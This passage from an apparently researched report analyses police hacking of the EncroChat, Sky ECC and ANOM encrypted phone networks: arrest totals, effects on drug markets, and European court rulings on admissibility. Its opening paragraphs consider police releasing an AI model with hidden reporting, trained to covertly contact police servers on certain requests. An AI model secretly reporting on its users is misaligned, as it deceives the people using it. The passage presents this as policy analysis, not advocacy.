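It would also be harder to argue that every customer was a suspect. The BGH relied on ANOM's high price and restricted sales. Police could copy both, but an AI model without safeguards also appeals to security researchers, novelists and people with embarrassing medical questions. A cheap service that was easy to find would collect their requests as well, while an expensive one available only through criminal resellers would strengthen the legal argument but leave far fewer users to catch.

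An AI service run by police would write the answers its users received, whereas ANOM carried messages that traffickers wrote to each other. If a user asked for ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until they pay) and the service produced a working version, police would have made the malware. They could refuse, or return a program that quietly failed, but customers would eventually notice and leave. The Finnish court's comparison of ANOM with an ordinary messaging platform would be much less convincing for an AI service. So would its finding on incitement, at least for a user who could not have written the program without help.

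Police could limit the harm by running the service briefly and answering only low-risk requests. That might be enough to identify people already suspected for other reasons. The evidence would be weaker than ANOM's, since asking how to commit a fraud is not the same as agreeing with someone to commit one.

A police-run AI service might also act as a deterrent. One of the FBI's aims with ANOM was to "shake the confidence in this entire industry", and exposing one police-run service might make criminals wary of other AI services. But criminals who no longer trusted those services could move to a local model, where police would see less than before.

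A model that police released for download would be much less useful to them than ANOM. A weights file cannot send anything by itself. A separate program on the user's computer loads it and produces the answers there, so police would not receive copies as they did of ANOM messages. Police could bundle the model with a chat program that sent them copies, but a careful user could load the weights into different software or disconnect the computer from the internet. Police might be able to train a model that acts as an agent, using other programs and the internet on the user's behalf, to contact their server when it received certain requests. This would fail on any machine without a connection, and anyone monitoring the network traffic might notice it.

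Police would also have little control over who downloaded a model with hidden reporting. ANOM's distributors checked their buyers, which gave the FBI a rough way to select criminals. Wahl argues that an operation like ANOM still could not single out suspects in advance, which German surveillance law requires. A free model good enough to attract criminals would also attract many other people. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has millions of downloads a month, while ANOM had about 12,000 phones over the whole operation. Hidden reporting on that scale would mostly monitor innocent people.

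The FBI could also shut ANOM down when it chose. If police published a capable model without safeguards, they could not withdraw it. Once the operation became public, criminals could strip out the reporting software and keep using the model.

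## What the intercepted messages yielded

Police obtained over a billion messages from Sky ECC and 115 million from EncroChat. They have used these messages to make arrests since 2020, and courts were still passing sentences in October 2026. The agencies have published large totals for arrests, prison terms and seizures, which are good evidence that the messages helped police catch and convict people. It is much harder to show that the operations reduced the drug trade or its violence, and the few independent studies suggest that any lasting effect was small.

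### The official totals

Three years after the EncroChat hack, French and Dutch authorities added up the results from all the countries that had used the data. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) reports 6,558 arrests and 7,134 years of imprisonment. Police seized or froze almost €900 million, most of it cash, and seized 103.5 tonnes of cocaine, 163.4 tonnes of cannabis and 923 weapons. They classed 197 of the people arrested, about 3%, as "High Value Targets".

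British police called their part of this Operation Venetic. On 2 July 2020, less than three weeks after EncroChat's warning to its users, the National Crime Agency (NCA) announced 746 arrests and the seizure of £54 million in cash and 77 firearms. Two years later, according to the NCA's *Operation Venetic* (2022), UK police had arrested 2,864 people. Prosecutors had charged 1,571 of them, and courts had convicted 383.

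The Sky ECC infiltration led to fewer arrests at first. On 9 March 2021 police carried out hundreds of raids, arrested about 80 people in Belgium and the Netherlands and seized 17 tonnes of cocaine. Most of the results came later, as investigators worked through the stored messages. The Belgian figures show this best. They come from the Belgian Federal Police's *Opération Sky ECC en Belgique en quelques chiffres* (2025), which covers the first year, and from The Brussels Times' *Belgium's biggest bust* and Belga's *Already more than 1,200 people convicted in Sky ECC cases*.

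| Date of count | Cases | People convicted | Assets seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 196 new, 79 existing | Not given (455 arrested) | €40 million |
| March 2024 | 586 | 1,093 | Nearly €183 million |
| Early 2026 | 470 new, over 200 existing | Over 1,200 | Over €224 million |

The number of new cases seems to fall after 2024, most likely because the 2024 figure also included existing investigations to which police had added Sky ECC messages. Convictions have slowed to a little over 100 in the last two years, although investigators have now identified nearly 5,000 potential suspects. The prison terms total 3,684 years.

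### Warnings, evidence, maps and old leads

These totals combine the results of four different uses of the messages, and police needed different things for each.

A message about a planned killing is useful as a warning only if somebody reads it in time. During the EncroChat operation, Europol sent national police forces a live feed of threats to life. Computer Weekly reported that one set of threats concerned a judge. The National Crime Agency said in July 2020 that it had dealt with more than 200 threats to life. At the 2023 press conference, French and Dutch officials said about 100 assassinations had been prevented, according to The Record's *More than 6,500 arrested since French and Dutch police's EncroChat hack*. The second figure covers more countries and a longer period but is about half the first, so the officials must have been counting different things. Neither group explained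 how it decided that a threat was serious, or that the killing would otherwise have happened.

Sky ECC offered much less chance to prevent violence, because police read its messages live for only a few weeks and most of the rest were already months or years old when police read them.

Old messages can still be used as evidence at trial, however. According to the Belgian Federal Police (2025), courts imposed 6,699 years of imprisonment in the force's cases in 2024, and 1,893 of those years (28%) came from drug cases in which cracked networks such as EncroChat and Sky ECC had played a decisive role. This figure is more useful than the arrest totals because it leaves out cases where the messages were merely helpful, although the police still judged which cases qualified.

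The messages also led police to physical evidence. In June 2020, officers who had identified a man in Northern Ireland as an encrypted phone user searched his home and found more than £250,000 in cash, a banknote counter and cannabis (4NI's *Dunmurry Man Jailed For EncroChat-Linked Drugs Offences* (2026)). In the Netherlands, raids uncovered 19 methamphetamine laboratories and a torture chamber (VICE's *The EncroChat Hack Was Hailed as a Major Coup Against Gangsters*).

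Third, police used the messages to map criminal networks. Millions of messages from one network show how suppliers, transporters, money launderers and corrupt officials work together, while a single intercepted phone shows only one person's contacts. Europol sent nearly 700 packages of intelligence to other countries from the EncroChat data. From Sky ECC, Belgian investigators learned that people in the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Morocco and the Balkans were directing shipments through Antwerp without touching the drugs. A third of the messages were in Albanian. Belgium sent liaison officers to six countries, including Albania and Colombia, and the Emirates have extradited 13 suspects. The suspects in Belgium also included lawyers and an employee of the Antwerp prosecutor's office.

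Records of what someone asked an AI model could contain a warning of a crime or evidence for a trial. They would be much less useful for mapping a criminal network, because the user is writing to a program and would name suppliers or customers only by accident.

Finally, police can return to the messages years later with new questions. TechRadar's *Europol mapped a criminal network by analyzing encrypted comms* describes a cocaine and money-laundering case in which police arrested ten people and seized a tourist hotel. They used Sky ECC messages more than four years after the service closed. Belgian data has helped solve 15 murders and 15 attempted murders in Albania. In July 2026 a court in Reading sentenced three men in a drugs case that drew on EncroChat messages from spring 2020. The National Crime Agency had extradited one of them only the previous August.

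Part of the delay comes from the size of the archive and the languages in it. A member of the Belgian prosecutor's office told researchers in December 2024 that investigators were using artificial intelligence to follow money through the messages and to translate local dialects they had been unable to translate before. In some cases, though, police had the lead years before the sentence. The man in Northern Ireland was sentenced in October 2026, more than six years after police found the cash in his home.

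### What the totals leave out

As with ANOM, the totals come from agencies that were describing their own success and chose what to count and publish. Eurojust will not list the countries in the EncroChat total, citing continuing investigations, and Europol did not respond when The Record asked where the arrests took place.

The available country figures are very uneven. If the 6,558 arrests include the UK's, as seems likely, the UK accounts for at least 44% of them. France, which carried out the hack, reported only 165 arrests and 118 kilograms of cocaine from its 84 related cases. These differences must partly reflect how many users each country had, but probably also how many officers it assigned and what its police recorded as an EncroChat arrest.

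The share of arrests that led to a sentence also varied by place. By July 2025, according to Greater Manchester Police's *Operation Venetic EncroChat cases* (2025), 215 of the force's 269 arrests had led to a sentence and another 45 people were awaiting trial or sentence. In Scotland, police made 161 arrests and 76 people had been sentenced after six years (Holyrood's *Crime gang members who used encrypted devices sentenced to nearly 350 years*). The Scottish cases may be slower, but applying Manchester's rate to Scotland's arrests would greatly overestimate convictions there.

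The seizures look smaller when compared with the size of the trade. Police in many countries took three years to seize the 103.5 tonnes of cocaine in the EncroChat total, while Belgian customs alone seized 121 tonnes in 2023.

None of the published totals includes an estimate of what police would have achieved without the messages, which is the biggest omission. More than 500 National Crime Agency officers worked on Venetic in its first months. In the first year of the Sky ECC investigations, Belgian police spent over 600,000 hours on them, the equivalent of 493 full-time posts. Those officers would otherwise have worked on other investigations. Suppose a force makes 1,000 arrests from intercepted messages, and the same officers would have made 700 by ordinary methods. The messages would then have added 300 arrests, although the official total would be 1,000.

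The messages probably changed who police could catch, which a count of arrests would not show. Men who directed shipments from Dubai and never handled drugs are hard to convict by searching containers. The messages may therefore have helped police a great deal in catching the most senior offenders, even if many of the lower-level arrests would have happened without them.

### Did encryption protect people in court?

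*Going dark?* (Hartel and van Wegberg, 2023), an independent study, examines whether offenders who used encryption were harder to convict. It uses the 25,366 judgments that Dutch district courts published between 2015 and 2020, which were about 5% of all the courts' judgments and mostly concerned serious crimes.

The researchers found 6,619 judgments relevant to their question and sorted them by technology. In 439, the offender used a "PGP phone", a stripped-down handset sold for encrypted messaging, like those from EncroChat. In 2,390, the offender used WhatsApp. The other 3,790 were a comparison group in which police tapped, searched or located a phone but the offender used neither technology. The researchers kept all the PGP judgments and took random samples of the other two groups, which left 1,345 judgments.

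The conviction rates were nearly the same. Courts convicted 93.4% of PGP users, 94.8% of WhatsApp users and 91.9% of the comparison group, not counting purely procedural rulings. If the true rates were equal, differences at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in five (p = 0.213).

Police had to work harder for the PGP convictions, using technical powers such as phone taps, searches of seized phones and location data in 80% of those cases, compared with 60% of the WhatsApp cases. Encryption hides a message's content but not the phone's location. In one judgment, phone mast records showed that two men's phones had travelled together from Eindhoven to Amsterdam, where police stopped both men at a traffic check. The researchers suggest that courts usually have more evidence than they need, so losing one kind makes little difference.

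Their main caveat is that they could see only cases that reached court. If encryption stopped police from identifying a suspect or building a case, there was no judgment to count, so encryption could have protected most of the people who used it even with a 93% conviction rate. They asked the Netherlands Forensic Institute about investigations that never reached court, but no public data existed, and they state that their results do not support conclusions about the effect of encryption on investigations. The published record of AI misuse has the same gap.

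Another problem with the PGP group is that in some cases police had already got past the encryption by seizing a provider's servers or reading the offender's phone. The paper gives two very different figures for how often this happened, 83.3% of the 196 PGP investigations in one place and 36.7% in another. On either figure, the results are a poor guide to how prosecutors would manage if police had never broken into any network.

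In the same data, judgments mentioned unidentified participants in 71% of investigations with captured messages and 56% of those without, according to the earlier version of Hartel and van Wegberg's paper. The difference did not meet the strict 1% significance threshold they had set, so it may be due to chance. But it would make sense if police saw more people in the messages than they could name.

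In the study, Dutch prosecutors often won without reading the suspect's messages, because drug deals leave other traces, such as journeys, cash and accomplices. This is encouraging for crimes planned with a local AI model, since fraud and malware leave traces too. Those traces are of different kinds, though, and investigators still have to connect them to a person.

### Prices, supply and violence

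If the operations had seriously reduced the supply of drugs, prices should have risen or purity fallen. *Evaluating Cocaine Market Interventions* (Collins, Glantz and colleagues, 2025), an EU-funded study from the research network GI-TOC and RUSI's European office, is the fullest attempt to check this. It looked for effects on drug markets in six cases, including Sky ECC.

They found no lasting effect on the market. Belgian police told them that a kilo of cocaine cost €25,000 to €35,000 wholesale in 2021 and €24,000 to €26,000 in 2024. Cocaine sold in the EU was 45% purer in 2022 than in 2012. Sewage tests, which measure how much of the drug people use, showed increases in 49 of 72 European cities in 2023.

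Belgium and the Netherlands did look different for a while. Residues in the sewage of Brussels and Antwerp fell sharply in 2023, and Belgian customs seized 44 tonnes in 2024, over 60% less than the year before. But seizures rose in Spain, Sweden and several other countries. Collins and colleagues think traffickers moved to smaller ports and smaller loads, and they describe the link to Sky ECC as tentative. The timing supports their caution, because Belgian seizures kept rising for two years after the raids and the ports were tightening security at the same time.

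Like the police totals, this study has no comparison with what would have happened without the Sky ECC operation, but here the gap could make the operation look less effective than it was. Belgian cocaine prices might have fallen even further without it. The study can rule out only an effect large enough to outweigh the growth in supply from South America.

Later figures support the same conclusion. GI-TOC's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026) reports that seizures at the main ports dropped sharply in 2024 and 2025, while prices and availability still indicated a well-supplied market. This confirmation is not fully independent, since Collins also works for GI-TOC and the report relies partly on sources in the criminal underworld.

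There is some sign that Operation Venetic had a short-term effect on the British drug trade. For *Covid-19 and child criminal exploitation in the UK*, Brewster, Robinson and colleagues (2021) interviewed 46 professionals whose work brought them into contact with drug dealing. The interviewees reported that street prices did not noticeably change after the operation, but that wholesale prices rose by as much as £10,000 a kilo in some regions. Dealers may have accepted lower profits or sold weaker drugs for the same money. The pandemic was also disrupting the trade at the time, so the rise can't safely be attributed to the police.

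The evidence on violence is no more encouraging. Homicides in the Netherlands stayed roughly level from 2014 to 2024. In their account of 2022, the Belgian Federal Police reported more than 550 Sky ECC arrests in the Antwerp investigations but said attacks in the city had continued undiminished. Antwerp officials then recorded 91 incidents of drug-related violence in the first 11 months of 2024, 30% more than in the whole of 2023.

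This is consistent with the claim that police prevented killings in 2020. A hundred prevented deaths across many countries would be hard to see in national homicide figures, which vary from year to year. The warnings could have saved those people even if the market that produced the threats changed little.

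## Disputes over using the hacked messages in court

Chats about prices and quantities are hard to explain away, so defence lawyers in EncroChat and Sky ECC cases have mostly attacked the way police obtained them. Senior courts in France, Germany and England have rejected their main objections to the EncroChat evidence. But in October 2026 an Italian court excluded Sky ECC chats because the defendants had nowhere to challenge the French operation. The EU's highest court is now considering the same problem.

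That court is the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in Luxembourg, which interprets EU law when national courts ask it to. The separate European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds countries outside the EU, such as the UK.

### Collecting from everyone on the network

Police usually tap a phone because they suspect its owner, but in the EncroChat investigation they suspected the company and copied messages from every customer whose phone they could reach. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024), a Paris defence lawyer and a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, regard the operation as mass interception. They count 32,000 users in 122 countries, including nearly 4,600 in Germany.

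The French hacking power applies to machines, so investigators could use it without a list of suspects. According to *EncroChat*, a legal history by Salomé Lannier of the University of Luxembourg, a judge who authorises a "data capture" must specify the offence, the targeted system and the duration, but need not name a suspect.

In January 2025 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, considered whether such a broad operation was proportionate. It assessed the hack against the CJEU's rulings on data retention, which generally forbid states to make telecoms companies keep everyone's traffic data in case the police want it. The court found the EncroChat operation sufficiently targeted. Investigators had needed authorisation for specific systems, such as servers identified by their internet addresses and the devices connected to them. In the court's view the operation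 was also not mass surveillance, because it had reached only EncroChat users, even though it had reached all of them.

A data retention law covers people who have done nothing except own a phone, while EncroChat's customers had sought out an expensive product from a few discreet sellers. But limiting an operation to one service's users does little by itself to make it targeted. WhatsApp's users are also a defined group whose phones connect to identifiable servers, and few judges would call copying all their messages a targeted measure. The reasoning also requires that having an EncroChat phone is itself a ground for suspicion, which German judges said openly about ANOM phones.

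For EncroChat, the evidence for that premise is circumstantial, such as the price and the secretive sales, and nobody has measured how many users were innocent. Partouche and Berthélémy report more than 6,500 arrests, or roughly one for every five users. The other four-fifths may include many criminals whom police never identified, so the ratio doesn't show whether the premise is true.

Lannier thinks the Court of Cassation read the CJEU's data retention rulings too narrowly. More broadly, she complains that the French courts have never fully examined whether the hacking was necessary and proportionate, partly because defendants chose to argue about technical questions. She also cites the French scholar M. Lassalle, who argues that a power this intrusive needs an especially clear and precise legal basis.

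A ruling from February 2023 partly supports that concern. A defendant objected that one of the judge's orders set no time limit. The Court of Cassation replied that an order that only adds technical details does not need one. It also held that the one-month authorisation of 30 January 2020 had started to run only on 1 April, when the implant began working. On this reading, police can hold a hacking authorisation for two months before its time limit starts to run.

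No European court has settled this question. Tamara Ćapeta, the CJEU adviser who gave an opinion on EncroChat in 2023, saw no conflict with the data retention rulings, according to *AG*, eucrim's summary of the opinion. But the CJEU ruled only on the sharing of the data, and the Strasbourg court has not ruled on the question.

### Stored messages and intercepted messages

English courts had to decide whether police had intercepted the hacked messages in transmission or taken them from storage, a question that could have wrecked hundreds of prosecutions. The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 bars prosecutors from using the content of messages that police intercepted in transmission. The usual justification is that the ban keeps interception methods out of open court. Police may, however, use messages taken from storage if they had lawful authority, such as a warrant for equipment interference,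 the Act's term for authorised hacking of a device or system.

Defendants therefore argued that the implant had captured their messages as the phone sent them, while prosecutors argued that it had copied them from the phone's storage. The user loses the same privacy either way.

On 5 February 2021, the Court of Appeal ruled for the prosecution in *A v R*. The appeal judges accepted the trial judge's finding of fact that the implant downloaded the messages from the handset. They then had to address the possibility that a message was stored on the phone while the phone was also sending it.

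Under the Act, someone can intercept a message while the system is transmitting it "and" at any time when the system is storing it. Pump Court Chambers' *Decoding EncroChat admissibility* explains that the judges gave weight to the word "and". Since the two descriptions do not exclude each other, a message can be in storage and in transmission at the same moment. A message that police copied from storage therefore counted as stored, even if the phone was also transmitting it.

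According to the barrister Alexandra Wilson, the copying still counted as interception, but a targeted equipment interference warrant gave police lawful authority for it. The messages therefore fell within an exception to the ban on intercepted content, so the jury could see them.

According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about state surveillance in the UK, the head of the National Crime Agency (NCA) had to ask for the agency's first warrant to be cancelled because it did not properly explain what the interceptions would do. Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, approved a replacement on 26 March 2020, only six days before the French attack. Without the replacement, the NCA would have lacked the authority on which the Court of Appeal relied.

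Defendants tried again with new expert evidence and an "alternative hypothesis" about how the implant had worked, and the Court of Appeal ruled on their challenge in October 2021. In *R v Murray and Others* (2023), the same court treated the two earlier rulings as settling the main points of principle.

The CJEU took a wider view of interception in *M.N.*, its EncroChat judgment of 30 April 2024, when it interpreted "interception of telecommunications" in the EU directive on European Investigation Orders. According to Lannier, the court gave the phrase an EU-law meaning, independent of national definitions, that covers infiltrating a device to gather communications, including messages already stored there.

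The English and EU rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the English judges also regarded the copying as interception and only had to decide whether it was a kind that prosecutors could use. In England, a finding that police took the messages in transmission would have kept them out of court, whereas under EU law a finding of interception means that the country doing it must inform the other countries where the phones are.

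In October 2022 the French Court of Cassation noted that France's data capture provision does not distinguish between stored data and data in transit, so it saw no need to decide which kind the captured data was. Defendants in Australia raised a similar argument about the copying of ANOM messages, but Parliament changed the law before the High Court could rule on it.

### Moving the messages to another country

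Most of the people whose messages France collected lived in other countries, so the data had to cross a border before it could be used to convict them. Within the EU, the main instrument for such transfers is the European Investigation Order. According to Eurojust's *Case-law by the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2025), a state that receives an order must carry it out unless the directive governing these orders allows it to refuse or postpone. This obligation follows from mutual recognition, the principle that EU states accept each other's judicial decisions.

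Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office retrieved the German users' messages from a Europol server, as eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case* recounts, and prosecutors in Frankfurt then issued orders asking France to agree to their use in court. In March 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the prosecutors could issue these orders and that the messages could be used as evidence.

The Regional Court in Berlin disagreed. Its judges thought that only a judge should have been able to issue the orders, because the intrusion was serious and the police did not suspect any of the affected people individually. They doubted that the orders were necessary and proportionate, given how indiscriminately France had collected the data. They were also concerned that French secrecy prevented anyone from checking the data's integrity, and that France might have failed in its duty to notify Germany.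 In October 2022 they sent a long list of questions to the CJEU.

In *M.N.*, the CJEU (2024) distinguished between collecting data and asking for a copy of it. German law requires a judge's approval for hacking, but the Frankfurt prosecutors had only asked France for a copy of existing data. The court held that if German law lets a prosecutor obtain existing data from another German investigation without a judge, the prosecutor can also request such data from France without one.

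Suppose police in Munich had lawfully collected a set of messages and a prosecutor in Frankfurt wanted a copy for a different case. The approval requirements for that request would also apply if the messages were in Paris.

The CJEU used the same distinction to reject the argument about suspicion. Germany requires individual suspicion for hacking, so a German court could not insist on it for a transfer. The German court also could not insist on Germany's rules for verifying the data. The directive contains no such requirements, and the CJEU declined to create them.

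This reading of the directive is coherent, but its result is uncomfortable because a country can obtain evidence that its own law might not have allowed it to collect, provided a neighbour collects it first. This can happen without the countries conspiring, since France had its own reasons for attacking EncroChat.

The directive protects against this by imposing a duty to notify. According to Computer Weekly's *European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat*, the CJEU found that France should have formally notified Germany that it was intercepting phones there and given it 96 hours to object. Germany could then have demanded an end to the monitoring or set conditions on the use of the results.

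Notifying the other country is probably a weak safeguard in practice, because that country decides whether to object and its police may want the data. A German authority offered thousands of drug dealers' messages would have had little incentive to refuse them. The users had the most to lose, but they could not have known there was anything to object to.

The CJEU answers the questions a national court refers to it, and that court must then apply the answers in deciding the case. The answers also bind other national courts facing a similar issue. In *M.N.*, the CJEU left the admissibility of the evidence mostly to national law but set one limit. A court must disregard evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a dominant influence on the findings of fact. How much this helps a defendant depends on what "effectively" requires when the method of collection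 is secret.

The legislation may also change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in June, would replace the current directive on European Investigation Orders with a recast version.

### Testing the evidence when the method is secret

French investigators may use technical means that the state classifies as defence secrets. In 2022, defendants challenged the rules on this, arguing that they could not properly contest a message without knowing how police had obtained it. They also objected that the decision to use such means could be made by a public prosecutor, who in France answers to the executive and so is not an independent judge.

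The Court of Cassation thought these arguments serious enough to refer to the Constitutional Council, which decides whether French legislation complies with the constitution. In April 2022 the Council upheld the rules, relying on the safeguards around them:

- Investigators can use data capture only for a limited list of serious offences linked to organised crime.
- They must seal the data, and put in the case file a report on the installation of the device and a description or transcript of the relevant material.
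- The head of the technical body must sign a certificate attesting the "sincerity" of decrypted results.
- A court can ask the government to declassify information.

Lannier points out that nobody has defined "sincerity". It might mean that the technicians left out nothing that would help the defence, or only that the data is authentic. A defendant needs both assurances, because a selection of genuine messages can still be misleading.

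In October 2022 the Court of Cassation held that a lower court should not have ignored a defendant's complaint that there was no certificate. The following year it held that the certificate requirement did not apply to EncroChat messages, because police had captured them in readable form and there was no decryption to certify.

One of the safeguards that had persuaded the Constitutional Council to accept the secrecy therefore gave EncroChat defendants no protection. The court may well have been right about how the implant worked, but defendants had not seen the whole case file and had to trust the judges on a technical finding that removed one of their rights. In January 2025 the court repeated the finding but required the investigating judge to ensure that the reports on installing the implant are in the file, even if the defendant does not ask for them.

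Three things might be wrong with a set of captured messages, and secrecy matters to them in different degrees.

Attribution, meaning who was holding the phone, is the easiest point to dispute without technical information. Users had pseudonyms, so prosecutors have to link each pseudonym to a person through what the user wrote and did. If someone mentions a daughter's birthday, or the phone was near a suspect's home every night, the defence can check this as well as the police can. Attribution is harder when people share phones, and in the Italian Sky ECC case the defence argued that several people had used the same devices.

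Integrity, meaning whether the text is what the user really wrote, can also be checked to some extent. If police infected both phones in a conversation, they should have two copies of it, and the copies should match. The defence can compare them only if it gets both sets of data.

Completeness is the hardest to test. The implant often stopped working, so some messages are probably missing from the record. If the message before "yes, bring ten" is missing, "ten" could mean kilograms of cocaine or chairs. A defendant can say that something is missing but can't show what it was, and a list of selected messages will not reveal the gap.

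French procedure adds to the difficulty. In a second decision in October 2022, the Court of Cassation rejected a complaint that there was no proof that police had sealed the data properly. It held that an irregularity does not justify annulling evidence unless the defendant shows that it caused actual harm. That rule is sensible when the defendant can examine the material, but a defendant can't look for evidence of harm in raw files that only the police have.

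The secrecy is meant to keep criminals from learning how an attack worked and defending against the next one. That justification is weaker for EncroChat now than it was in 2022, because Duncan Campbell published much of the method in August 2026. In many cases, prosecutors can also corroborate the messages without the implant's source code, for example when police find drugs in a garage mentioned in a chat. The risk from keeping the method secret is greatest when the chats are nearly the only evidence.

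### Finding a court that will hear the objection

Defendants in France can challenge the French hacking operation, and the Court of Cassation has gradually made this easier. Defendants do not have to admit to owning a phone before contesting the capture of its data, because that would force them to choose between self-incrimination and a remedy. The court set this rule in October 2022 and applied it again in March 2025, when it overturned a decision rejecting a man's challenge because he denied using EncroChat. Defendants in other French cities can ask the investigating judge in Lille, where the case began, for access to the original file. If the capture reports entered the file only after the charges, the defendant has six months from the next questioning to object.

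Defendants on trial outside France have found it much harder to get a judge to review the interception. In *M.N.*, the CJEU in effect told German courts not to re-examine the French collection. Ćapeta's opinion had suggested that defendants could instead challenge the interception warrants in France, but Computer Weekly reported at the time that the French government disputed this in its submissions to the Strasbourg court.

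That court decided *A.L. and E.J. v France* in September 2024. The two applicants faced prosecution in the UK based on EncroChat data, and complained that France had violated their rights to privacy, a fair trial and an effective remedy. The court declared the case inadmissible, without examining the hacking, because the applicants had not first used the remedies available in France. It relied on a French legal provision that gives people affected by a European Investigation Order the same remedies as in a comparable French case. The court accepted the French government's argument on this point, which is hard to reconcile with the position Computer Weekly had reported.

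Lannier objects that foreign defendants could hardly be expected to find the right French procedure when nobody had told them that France had their data. Lannier also objects that it was uncertain whether French courts would listen to them, since they were not parties to any case in France.

Her second doubt proved justified in the Sky ECC litigation. According to Computer Weekly's *French court ruling may lead to legal challenges*, the French courts refused to let a German citizen contest the lawfulness of the hacking, and he could not have the operation reviewed in Germany either. In September 2025 the Court of Cassation asked the CJEU whether EU law permits France to leave such a person without a remedy (Case C-625/25, *Prudniez*).

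The man's lawyers belong to the Joint Defense Team, a network of defence lawyers whose *SkyECC before the CJEU* (2026) describes the case and calls the gap between the two legal systems a judicial blind spot. According to this partisan account, France, Sweden and the Czech Republic oppose a remedy in France, while Estonia and the European Commission think that the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires one.

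Sweden argues that the trial court in Germany already protects the defendant, and that France owes no remedy if its law would not provide one in a comparable domestic case. The German court can make sure that the defendant gets to respond to the messages as evidence, which is useful, but it cannot rule on whether French police acted lawfully in collecting them in France.

#### The Italian acquittals

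The defence in an Italian mafia case successfully argued that the missing remedy was a reason to exclude the evidence. The case concerned the Gallace group from Guardavalle in Calabria. Italy had obtained the Sky ECC chats from France through three European Investigation Orders. Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026) describes the proceedings.

Defence lawyers at first made the usual objections and lost. They argued that the interception was untargeted and that Italy had received only spreadsheets instead of a forensic copy, with metadata missing and the messages not in continuous sequence. Italy's supreme court would not let an Italian judge review how France had gathered the evidence. In October 2025 it ruled that defendants could complain in Italy about a breach of their rights abroad only after exhausting their remedies in the country where it occurred.

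So the lawyers set out to exhaust them. The French authorities ignored their requests, or refused them because the defendants were not parties to the French case. In January 2026 the defence asked the Italian judge to send France a European Investigation Order of her own, telling it to preserve its case file so that the defendants could exercise their rights. The judge agreed, and in June the supreme court dismissed the prosecution's appeal. France then declined to carry out the order. It saw no risk of losing the data, since the proceedings were still open and the file was available to the parties, though the Italian defendants were not among them.

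On 9 October 2026, the court in Catanzaro excluded all the Sky ECC chats from the case. France had informally given Italy some material in November 2024, but the court held that this could not replace a formal order, a decision recognising that order, and notice to the people concerned. The judge acquitted the defendants of every charge that rested only on the chats, including membership of a mafia-type association.

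The judgment is not final, and a higher court may reverse it, but its reasoning is hard to dispute. If a defendant must complain in France first, and France will not hear the complaint, then either the Italian court hears it or no court does. The judge could not review the French operation herself, so she excluded the evidence it produced.

#### The Advocate General's opinion

The CJEU had scheduled the Advocate General's opinion in *Prudniez* for 19 November 2026. An Advocate General advises the court by proposing an answer before the judges rule. Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that Advocate General Andrea Biondi sided with the defendant on the main point. The court had not yet given judgment. It often follows such opinions but does not have to.

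In Biondi's view, a person on trial abroad should in principle have the same opportunity to contest the interception as a defendant in a comparable French case. Dutch or German judges may trust that French police followed the rules without investigating French methods themselves. But a judge must still review the interception, and that review should take place in France, where the interception happened.

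Biondi did not conclude that courts must exclude the evidence in the meantime, so the opinion supports the Catanzaro court's main criticism of France but not its solution. It could even hurt the Italian defendants. If France has to open its courts to them, an Italian appeal court might reasonably send them there and restore the chats to the file until a French judge has ruled. Biondi also did not suggest that the hacking was unlawful or the messages unreliable.

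Crimesite lists several open questions. A French procedure would be of limited use if lawyers could not see technical information about the hack, which France might refuse to release. It is also unclear what would happen to convictions in other countries if a French judge eventually found the operation unlawful.

The effect in the Netherlands is also uncertain because Biondi dealt with data sent under European Investigation Orders, whereas many Dutch cases use data shared within the joint investigation team that France, Belgium and the Netherlands set up. Evidence gathered within such a team largely falls outside the directive. The Dutch lawyer Justus Reisinger, who helped bring the *Prudniez* case, told Crimesite that Dutch defendants should have access to French courts regardless of the exact procedure, and he expects more of them to try.

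### The conditions under which the evidence survived

In the cases where EncroChat and Sky ECC messages have withstood challenge, prosecutors could usually rely on the following:

1. A judge in the country doing the hacking had authorised it in advance, for a specified system, under a statute that covered this kind of data capture.
2. The operation was confined to one network, and the courts accepted that its customers were a narrow enough group.
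3. The way police captured the messages fitted the trial country's rules on evidence. In England, this meant copying from storage under a valid equipment interference warrant.
4. The prosecuting country requested a copy of data that already existed, using a power its prosecutors also had at home.
5. Defendants could read and answer the messages used against them, and could not show that secrecy had harmed their case.

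The first and fourth conditions are the most secure. Police planning another operation can satisfy them with careful paperwork, and the CJEU has directly endorsed the transfer rule. The third depends on the country. An English court might have excluded the same messages if the implant had read them from the network connection, whereas French law would have treated both methods the same.

The second condition is harder to reproduce because it depends on who uses the service. Police could not easily meet it for a popular messaging app or open-weight AI model, whose users are mostly innocent.

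The fifth condition is the most likely to change. Courts have often presumed that the foreign police acted lawfully and left the defendant to prove otherwise, without requiring that a judge be available to hear the proof. If the CJEU follows Biondi, France will have to provide such a judge. The Catanzaro judgment, if it stands, would go further, because a prosecutor could lose the messages as evidence when the collecting country refuses to provide one. Cases built almost entirely on chats would be most at risk. Where police also found drugs, cash or weapons, the prosecution might survive without the messages, unless the defence could show that the messages led police to the find and that the court should exclude that evidence too.

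## Where criminals went after each network closed

EncroChat and Sky ECC together had more than 100,000 users, and police have arrested only a minority of them. The rest had to find another way to communicate or stop. Their choices are relevant to AI because closer monitoring by AI providers may drive some users to local models.

### Displacement, deterrence and disruption

Displacement is the movement of offenders to another service, place or method after enforcement closes one. Waldner and Moeller (2024), in *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, distinguish spatial displacement (offending somewhere else), temporal displacement (at another time) and tactical displacement (in another way). Online, moving somewhere else may require only a new account on another website.

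Deterrence means that people stop offending or do it less because they fear arrest. Lasting disruption means that the activity stays smaller after people have had time to adjust, for example because nobody can replace a supplier who has gone. One operation can affect different people in different ways. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, which covers 12 dark-web markets in 2019, found signs of both deterrence and displacement after closures.

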